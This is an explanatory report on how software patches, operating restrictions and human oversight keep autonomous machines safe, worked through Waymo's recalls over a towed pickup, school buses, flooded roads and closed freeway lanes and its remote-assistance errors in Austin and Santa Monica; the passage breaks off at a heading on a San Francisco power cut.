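# Human oversight and rapid software patching as safety mechanisms for autonomous machines

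## How patches and human oversight are meant to keep a machine safe

An autonomous machine is a machine or software system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, but some air-defence missile batteries, share-trading programs and AI agents (programs that work through a task on a computer by themselves) also qualify. Developers cannot test such a machine in every situation it will meet, so some faults show up only after release. To guard against these faults, developers send corrected software to machines already in use and keep people in a position to watch, advise or stop them.

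A patch is a software change that corrects a fault in machines already in use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when needed, to reduce its risks. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects a single action before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. On that reading, patching is a slow kind of oversight that takes weeks, while a person with a stop button has only seconds to act.

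### The patch cycle

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives dates for most of one patch cycle in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, one of its cars hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had riders, and nobody was hurt.

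Those collisions were how the problem was detected. Developers would rather find problems before a crash, and Waymo has since automated much of the search. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic that flags poor driving in its driving logs, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds feedback from riders and communities as another source. Guidance for software makers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024), written with the FBI and an Australian partner, recommends treating near misses as real incidents, since they provide the same information without the harm.

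Engineers next diagnose the fault. Waymo's engineers found that the pickup and the tow truck pointed in persistently different directions, which caused the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patch corrects something other than the cause, which undermines every later step.

Engineers used to write a patch by editing the faulty instructions, but a driving system that has learned from data has no single faulty line to edit. Waymo's engineers generate examples of better behaviour for the situations that the Critic flagged and retrain the system on them. Retraining can also change how the car drives in situations nobody meant to change. If an update introduces a fault into behaviour that was correct before, the fault is called a regression.

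Validation therefore has to show that the patch fixed the old fault and caused no regressions. Much of this testing happens in simulation. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other cars don't react to the simulated taxi, so Waymo uses "closed-loop" simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to what the taxi does. A safety review follows. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a safety-relevant software update gets the same analysis as the original launch, against twelve acceptance criteria.

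Waymo's Critic, simulator and driving system all derive from one underlying AI model, so all three could in principle miss a situation that the model misreads. This could weaken the Critic as a check on the driving system, which Waymo says risks "grading its own homework" without a good Critic. Complaints from riders and reports from outsiders do not depend on the model, which is a good reason to keep collecting them.

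Developers usually deploy patches as over-the-air updates, which reach the machines wirelessly, without a workshop visit. CISA recommends a staged rollout, in which the developer sends the update to a small share of machines and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. The agency also wants an emergency stop for the rollout and a written plan for rollback, the return of machines to an earlier software version. In the Phoenix case, Waymo sent out the first updates on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. About 444 vehicles were involved, according to the local news report *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (Fronteras Desk, 2024).

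Finally, developers confirm that every machine runs the new version and that the fault has stopped recurring. This is slow for rare faults. A fleet has to drive about three million miles without a repeat before its developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one per million miles. Road mileage alone would probably never be enough to confirm a fix for something as odd as a pickup travelling backwards at an angle, so the developer has to rely on simulation.

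Waymo filed a recall in February 2024, weeks after it had patched every car. A recall is the formal process by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and fixes it, and the fix may be software alone.

A developer who cannot wait for a patch can impose an operating restriction, which bars the machine from certain places, conditions or actions. This requires knowing where the fault occurs but not why, so a restriction can take effect days or weeks before a patch. However, it reduces the service the machine can provide. Waymo did not interrupt its taxi service for the towed-truck update, so cars with the old software presumably kept carrying passengers until they were updated.

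### In the loop, on the loop, on call

The usual terms for human oversight describe what a machine does while a person decides. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets them out for weapons, but they apply equally well to cars. With a human in the loop, the machine may not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene while the machine is working. A household thermostat operates this way when its owner is away, and the owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home.

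A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, which seems the safest arrangement but is also the slowest. A car on a motorway cannot wait for someone to approve every lane change. The protection also depends on the person exercising real judgement. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that some organisations employ a person merely to approve what the computer has already decided, which gives an automated process the appearance of oversight.

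A human on the loop lets the machine run at full speed, but there is a delay between a failure and its correction. The machine keeps running while the person recognizes that something is wrong and works out what to do.

People often confuse this second arrangement with remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle without steering it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, calls remote assistance "event-driven" in its vocabulary of automated driving, and excludes from it the driving task, taking over when the automation fails, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Waymo's practice fits this definition. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They answer requests from a car, and its software may use or reject the answer. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time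 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which is far too few to watch them all.

So remote assistance helps only when the software detects uncertainty in its own output. The software may request help with a blocked street or a confusing set of cones, but it sends no request when it makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, and staff in the operations centre don't learn of the error until afterwards.

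### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a human overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have the power to intervene, such as a working stop button or the authority to overrule an output. They must know enough about the situation to recognize an imminent risk and the action that would avert it. They must be alert and able to carry through a decision. And they must be motivated to do the job properly.

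These conditions rule out many arrangements that count as oversight on paper. An arrangement with a broken stop button clearly fails them. So does one in which watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind drifts, because the overseer has the button and the training but is not fit to use them when needed. Time pressure can remove two conditions at once, since someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may neither understand it nor reach the control.

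Sterz and colleagues add that moral responsibility for an outcome also requires power, knowledge and fitness. An overseer who lacks one of them is therefore the wrong person to blame. Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of control" for cases where a person is charged with preventing harm but has no real means of doing so.

Reliability makes oversight harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because turning one's attention elsewhere is then reasonable. The benefits of patches and oversight therefore don't simply add up, since each successful patch gives the overseer fewer errors to catch, less practice at catching them, and less reason to look.

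Motivation depends partly on how the employer designs the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, which left under 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their task and of where the AI was likely to be wrong. The researchers ran these sessions as design workshops and did not measure how many errors people caught, so the findings are better evidence about the experience of the job than about its results.

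Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge a human overseer needs, because a marking system and a factory robot require different amounts. One can at least calculate the time available.

### Whether there is time to step in

The time to harm is the time between the first sign of a fault and the moment after which nobody can avoid the damage. Oversight prevents the harm only if:

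notice + understand + decide + act + machine response < time to harm

A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second. If three seconds pass between the first sign of trouble and the moment a supervisor in the driver's seat engages the brakes, the car travels 87 metres in that time. (Measured response times vary widely; three seconds is only a round figure.) A hard stop on a dry road, at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, takes about another 60 metres, so the supervisor needs roughly 147 metres in all.

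Now suppose a stalled truck is in the lane and the first sign of trouble comes 120 metres before it. The car would reach the truck in about four seconds, but to stop in time it must brake at least 60 metres before the truck, and it reaches that point in two seconds. The time to harm is therefore two seconds. The supervisor needs three, so the car hits the truck at about 44 mph.

That is much better than 65 mph, and it supports Scharre's point that a person who steps in too late to prevent a failure may still limit the damage. But when a supervisor is not paying attention in dense traffic at highway speed, Scharre calls the chance to grab the wheel "merely the illusion of control". At 15 mph, the car travels only 20 metres in the same three seconds and needs three more metres to stop, so an attentive person has a real chance.

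The first sign of a fault can come later than people assume. Until the point where braking should have begun, the driver can't tell a car that is about to brake from one that has failed to see the truck. If the software normally brakes fairly late, most of the safety margin has gone by the time the driver learns of the fault.

Chemical engineers have made this comparison for years. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, require an operator to "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act" in less than the process safety time, which they estimate like this:

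process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

In one example, a compressor's alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4 degrees a minute (a rate invented for illustration), the operator would have ten minutes to respond. Industry guidance recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm of this kind. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a unit of a chemical plant, and in all three the available time was well below that minimum. They concluded that an alarm plus an operator did not count as effective protection for that unit.

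Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the same advice in *Why is alarm management an issue?* Alarms should be set early enough for operators to complete their response before conditions escalate. Where no setting is early enough, engineers install an automatic shutdown. Waymo's driverless cars have a similar backstop against collisions, a separate onboard validation layer that checks each path the driving software proposes.

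### How many incidents before the fix arrives

For patches the clock runs in weeks, and a large fleet meets the same fault again and again while its developer works:

expected incidents = (incidents per mile × fleet miles per week × weeks until the fix is everywhere) + incidents that a partial fix leaves

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. If a fault caused one incident per million miles, the fleet would have about two incidents a week. That rate and the repair times below are hypothetical.

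| What the developer does | Expected incidents |
|---|---|
| Gets a complete fix to every car after five weeks | 10 |
| Gets a fix for four cases in five to every car after five weeks, and the rest after five more | 12 |
| Keeps cars out of the situation from the end of week one until a complete fix | 2 |
| Gets a complete fix to every car after five weeks, with twice the fleet mileage | 20 |

The restriction helps far more than any plausible speedup of the patch, provided the developer can tell which situations to forbid. Growth increases the number of incidents, so a company that doubles its mileage has to halve its repair time to keep that number level, even if its cars drive as well as before.

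The formula overstates the total somewhat, because each car stops adding to it once updated. Waymo's towed-truck patch took 32 days to reach the last car. If the cars switched over at a steady pace once the rollout began, the average car ran the old software for about 20 of those days.

The regulator had a single media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. It inferred that other such incidents had probably happened already, based on the accumulated mileage and its contacts with Waymo.

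### The same software in every machine

Patches can work this well because the machines in a fleet run copies of the same software. When a human driver learns from a near miss, the lesson doesn't reach other drivers, but when Waymo corrected its prediction of towed vehicles, every car in the fleet received the correction. Every car had also had the fault, which is why a second car could hit the same pickup minutes after the first. Scharre warns armies that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in all identical weapons, so commanders should add up the damage that all of them could do if they failed together.

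A bad patch spreads by the same route. If a developer sends a regression to the whole fleet at once, every machine gets the fault, including those that had been working well.

Staged rollout is the main defence against regressions. It works very well for common failures but is nearly useless for rare ones. If an update prevents machines from starting, the developer will see that within minutes on the first few machines. Suppose instead that the update causes one collision per million miles, again an invented rate, in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If the developer starts with one per cent of the fleet, those cars will cover 20,000 miles in the first week, with about a 2 per cent chance of a collision. The developer will probably see no collisions and release the update to the whole fleet, which will then have about two a week.

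Holding the rollout at one per cent for longer would help, but it would leave the original fault in the other 99 per cent of the fleet. CISA therefore tells software makers to weigh how fast an urgent security fix should go out compared with a routine change. Similarly, rollback removes the regression but brings back the original fault, so a developer who rolls back a safety patch may need to restrict the machines' operation until the next version is ready.

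## Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed freeways

### The school bus regression

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a software version that contained a rare regression of this kind. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. They must then wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm in. After the release, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus correctly but then drove past it too early.

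Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect to the regulator. The company's software already had features that keep a car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and they had not caused this behaviour before. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and it moved the car forward to clear the way.

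Each part of this software looks reasonable by itself. A car that never made way for a bus would be a nuisance, and engineers change prediction methods because they expect better predictions. The fault appeared only when the two parts interacted. To catch it in simulation, engineers would probably have needed a scene with a loading bus and a car standing where the software might class it as an obstruction, run long enough to see the car leave.

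The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the event, which the company later identified as the first known event of its kind. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta, possibly the same one, stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and down its left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened its first investigation, into the Atlanta car, on 17 October.

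During October, Waymo's engineers found the fault that was making its cars pass school buses more often and wrote a correction. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, an urgent patch that doesn't wait for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated the hotfix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. All 3,067 affected cars had the new software by 2 December, when the company's Safety Board decided on a recall.

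Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to update the last car, compared with 32 in the case of the towed pickup. The rollout took only 12 of the 56 days. The longest stretch, 38 days, was between the first event and the decision to send a hotfix, so Waymo could have saved the most time by recognising the pattern sooner. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November, nine days into the rollout. None of these events involved a collision.

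A rough estimate from these figures suggests that a cautious first stage of a staged rollout would probably not have caught the regression. At about two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or 1.5 million miles per citation. Citations undercount illegal passes, since the first known one produced no ticket. But even with five illegal passes for every ticket, one per cent of the fleet would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of making any illegal pass in a week.

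### Incidents after the patch

Waymo announced the recall on 5 December 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, reported a weaker claim, that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", which could be true even if some cars still passed stopped buses.

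Education Week (2026) reported that cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded 23 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles by late January 2026, and that a district spokesperson said the passes had continued after the recall. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining passes on 12 and 14 January along with the other Austin incidents. A remote assistant's error contributed to one of the Austin passes.

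On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to check whether the earlier recall had fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes NHTSA's opening document, adds that the agency wrote of "a large number of reported incidents" and marked the total as confidential.

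This is weaker evidence against the patch than it seems. The faulty release ran across the fleet for about two months, while the period after the patch includes most of a school year. If cars had illegally passed 12 buses in the two months before the patch and 16 in the eight school months after it, most of the incidents would have come after the patch even though the monthly rate had fallen from six to two. The fleet also grew during the year, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Without the real monthly counts, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell whether something like this happened.

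Even on that favourable reading, the later incidents need an explanation. The hotfix may have corrected the fault incompletely, or cars may have been passing buses for several reasons, of which Waymo had corrected one. The hotfix stopped the software from prioritising clearing the road over waiting for the bus, and it included other school bus improvements that Waymo did not specify. If a car failed to detect the flashing lights, or acted on bad advice from a remote assistant, the main correction would have made no difference. NHTSA intends to determine the causes and whether the remedy was adequate.

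St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. If the problem is fixed, that reflects well on Waymo's later work, but it also means the problem lasted about four months after the November patch. The lack of citations may not show a fix, because the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and because a citation depends on someone seeing the car and deciding to write a ticket. Footage from the cameras on Austin's buses would be better evidence, because the school district collects it in the same way whether or not a ticket follows.

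Footage of one of the 19 violations reported by the Austin district, according to Claims Journal, shows a driverless car stopping briefly and then driving on while a student was crossing the street. School districts in both Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours. This restriction would have been easy to implement, since schools publish their hours. Waymo would have lost some morning and afternoon rides, but the restriction would have worked regardless of what caused a particular car to pass a bus.

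### A same-day restriction for flooded roads

Waymo imposed a restriction of this sort the following spring. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. On faster roads, the software could slow the car for such water without stopping it, and a car that enters deep water can go out of control.

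On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its cars' maps to bar them from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed its report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy. In its letter about the recall, NHTSA treated the restriction as an interim remedy and required Waymo to describe the permanent one in an amended report.

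Waymo needed only weather information and a list of roads, so every affected car had some protection within a day, before any patch existed. The change also didn't touch the driving software, which avoids the kind of regression that started the school bus case.

But this protection depends on accurate forecasts and maps. A blocked drain can flood a road that was not listed as flood-prone, and a car that reaches the water still has the old fault. Waymo called the restrictions "additional", which suggests that it already limited driving in some flood-prone conditions and that those limits had not kept this car off this road.

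### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway case began in the same month and has gone through the most rounds of repair. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo had driven on California highways for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway, and five more did the same on 19 April.

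Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about these events on 20 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the committee restricted freeway driving until the company had what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures. That was a sensible response to the Phoenix events, since the closures there were planned and Waymo could in principle learn of them beforehand.

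On 18 May, it did not stop seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between cones into neighbouring lanes with active construction. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that one Waymo took a couple through a construction zone at dangerous speed while police gave chase. Waymo found that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better list of planned closures would not correct the first error, because the car would still cross the cones to avoid another hazard.

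This time, Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May until it could find and correct the causes. On 16 June it began installing new software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had already entered a zone. Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

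Waymo imposed a broad restriction first and patched the software afterwards, which is the order that ought to limit harm most. During the halt, no driverless car could carry a passenger into a closed freeway lane. But Waymo ended the restriction when it decided that the patch was good enough, so safety after 25 June depended on that judgement.

Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Potter describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California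 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Nobody inside the car could have intervened, and the officer took some personal risk to do so from outside.

Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to the recall notice cited by Wilkins.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). By 17 November, when the DMV made its decision public, Waymo had also paused freeway service in its markets outside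 California.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a patch for that fault, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo finished correcting that fault on 6 November, before filing the recall, much as it had in the towed-truck and school bus cases.

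Waymo cannot lift the November restriction in California on its own, as it could with the halt it imposed on itself in May. It has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways, and the DMV has not said how long its review will take. In the meantime, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car. This restores human supervision on the roads where the software has done worst, although the specialist will have very little time to intervene at freeway speeds.

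### Did Waymo trust its fixes too soon?

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June 2026, months before the November events, Philip Koopman argues that Waymo made the same mistake over school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, writes that each time the company said a quick fix had handled the problem and kept operating, and then further problems emerged.

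He also objects to how long Waymo took to react. In his view, a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April, after the first car entered a construction zone in Phoenix, and would have had a procedure for taking cars out of service without waiting for five more incidents. He notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he allows that this may be a coincidence. He asks whether Waymo has quickly fixed other faults that never made the news or led to a recall.

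Waymo's reaction times varied a lot between the three faults:

| Fault | From first listed event to first restriction | From first listed event to a patch in every car |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Waymo declined to restrict service | 56 days |
| Flooded roads | Same day | No patch when Waymo filed its report, after 16 days |
| Freeway construction zones | At least 9 days | 79 days |

The freeway dates support Koopman's complaint about April. If Waymo had halted freeway driving after the first Phoenix entry, the five entries on 19 April would not have happened. This is easier to say in hindsight, since Waymo may have taken the first entry for a one-off, and a company that halted a whole type of service after every odd event would stop often. But the car had driven past closure signs into a construction zone, where people may be working on foot. One such event seems enough to justify at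 least a temporary halt to find out why it happened.

The flood recall fits Koopman's account less well. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the only event in its recall report and decided on a recall four days later, so it is hard to call the response slow. The description of those restrictions as "additional" supports Koopman better, because it means the limits Waymo already had were not enough.

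That bears on his broader lesson that short-term operating restrictions are hard to get right because no company can track every hazard as it arises. I think this is true of one kind of restriction and mostly false of another.

A rule that keeps cars out of known construction zones needs a complete and current list of those zones, so it fails when a crew sets up cones at an unlisted site. Waymo tried something close to this rule in April, and it failed to stop seven cars in May. The full halt to freeway driving, which needed no list, worked for as long as it lasted but eliminated much more service.

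Waymo changed its software on 6 November, kept driving on freeways, and had three more entries within three days. These events came after Koopman's article and support his argument more strongly than anything in it.

The June patch is a harder case for his argument, because it wasn't especially quick. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for 37 days, looked for the causes and changed how the software recognised and ranked construction zones. Cars still entered closed lanes in October, more than three months after freeway service resumed, and those events led to the November recall. More patience might have helped, but Waymo also seems to have lacked a reliable way to tell whether the fix had worked. These entries are so rare that a fleet can go weeks without one by luck, so if the summer was quiet, the patch would have looked like a success until October.

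Part of the difficulty may be that, in all of these cases, the software could have had the relevant information and still given it too little weight. It prioritized making way for school buses over waiting for them. On freeways, it sometimes prioritized avoiding another hazard over staying out of a closed lane. On the flooded road, it detected the water but only slowed the car.

An engineer can correct such an error by raising the weight, but the right weight depends on the situation. For example, a car that treats every cone as a wall may brake hard in fast traffic when a cone rolls into its lane, and a car that always stays stopped near a school bus may block an ambulance. Engineers therefore need to test each correction against the many situations in which the old priority was right. Koopman raises the possibility that Waymo's greater reliance on machine learning has made fixes harder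 to get right. The recall reports don't show whether this is true, but it would make sense, since retraining gives engineers less direct control over such priorities.

### The crash record and the near misses

Waymo's best defence is its overall safety record. According to Potter, the company claims its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. These are Waymo's own figures, and a company has some freedom in choosing which human drivers and roads to compare itself with. But the claimed difference could shrink considerably and Waymo's cars would still be safer than the average driver.

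If the figures are roughly right, they are a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road. An 82 per cent reduction means human drivers have five to six injury crashes for every one Waymo's cars have over the same distance. Most people who couldn't get a Waymo would presumably travel in a car with a human driver instead, so a complete shutdown over school buses could easily cause more injuries than it prevented.

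The argument is much weaker against a narrow restriction. Keeping cars away from schools for a few hours a day, or off freeways for a few weeks, gives up only a small part of the benefit and removes most of the particular danger. An average is also a poor measure of risk in rare situations. The fleet drives over 100 million miles a year, so one road worker badly hurt in a closed lane would hardly change its crash rate. Most of the miles behind the average were probably driven on ordinary streets, since Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about a year before the ban.

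Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the December recall. The comparison is fair because many drivers do this, but it is limited because their behavior can't be corrected with a software patch. Regulators can reasonably hold Waymo to a higher standard on a fault that it can correct in every car.

The other part of Waymo's case is that these faults did little damage. The company reported no collisions from the school bus fault. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reported injuries or deaths from the freeway entries in April and May. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the autumn, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

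In its report to NHTSA about the school buses, Waymo pointed out that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working while a car drove past a bus. A car that broke the rule about buses would still brake for a child it detected.

How much protection this gives depends on speed, because a child can step out from behind a bus, where the car's sensors could not have detected them. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops within about 1.5 metres at 5 mph. At 15 mph it needs about 6.5 metres, so if a child stepped out 5 metres ahead, the car would hit them at roughly 10 mph. The stop-arm rule protects children in this situation by requiring the car to be stopped when they appear.

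The absence of injuries on the freeways is only limited evidence of safety. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or construction zones 13 times in April and May and 11 times in October and November. Even with no injuries in those 24 entries, the true chance of an injury could be as high as about 12 per cent per entry (at 95 per cent confidence). The uncertainty is wider still because several of the cars entered the same zone on the same day, in similar conditions. If crews happened to be working further along the road on those days, the lack of injuries was due as much to luck as to safety.

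One of the faults behind the November recalls caused a collision at an intersection, after a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Claims Journal also reports that federal agencies are investigating a separate collision in January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to Education Week, and nobody has linked that collision to the school bus fault.

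## Remote helpers for driverless cars in Austin and San Francisco

At least one of the illegal passes after Waymo's November patch had a different cause from the software fault behind the school bus recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus as it should, sent a question to a remote assistant, and drove past the bus after the assistant gave the wrong answer. About three weeks earlier, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, which led many cars to send questions at once, and some waited at intersections until an assistant was free.

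### How a car gets advice

When a scene is ambiguous, Waymo's software sends a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and it is unclear which lane they close. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. Usually the assistant only answers the question, but in the most complex cases they propose a path, such as one that uses a private driveway to make room for a truck on a narrow street.

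The software keeps driving while it waits for a remote helper to answer. It may slow or stop the car, and it often resolves the question before anyone replies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks with a similar arrangement, told a US Senate inquiry that it requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody replies, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told the same inquiry in a letter that the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds".

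Assistants wait in a common pool between questions, and any available assistant with the right certification can take the next one. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean. A separate US-based group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions and the police.

Waymo says its cars sometimes send a question as an extra check, even when the software could confidently proceed. If the car waits for the reply, a person is in the loop for that one decision, although the car drives itself the rest of the time.

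### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus.

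A Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus's extended stop arms, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

The assistant had enough time to get the answer right. The Waymo was stopped and could have waited for the bus to leave, with only a short delay. The assistant had the power to keep it there, and the necessary information was in front of the car. The NTSB has not yet determined why the answer was wrong. The other cars driving past may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic, or the assistant may have rushed, since Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy.

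Waymo's software can reject advice, but this protects against some kinds of bad advice better than others. If an assistant proposes a path and a cyclist is about to cross it, the sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits. In Austin, the software had sent the question because it could not determine with confidence whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the "No", and accepting that answer removed the reason for the car to stay.

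A wrong "yes" holds up the car for perhaps a minute, but a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be crossing, so Waymo could reasonably require a second assistant to confirm any "no" about a school bus. If each assistant were wrong once in 100 times (an invented figure) and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. The real gain would be smaller because they would be looking at the same pictures. A second check would also take more of the assistants' time.

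Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and retrains them before they return to live work. Unlike a software patch, retraining corrects only that assistant, and the others have to be trained separately to avoid the same mistake.

### The collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days later, a remote assistant was involved in another event near a school, but only after a child had been hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue outside an elementary school in Santa Monica and hurried across the road between her car and the large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked by itself, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

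An assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. No assistant could have helped earlier. At 17 mph a car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so if advice took three seconds to arrive, the car would have travelled about 23 metres by then. Any protection the girl had came from the car's speed, sensors and brakes. Waymo says its assistants are not there to help with collision avoidance.

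### The power cut in San Francisco

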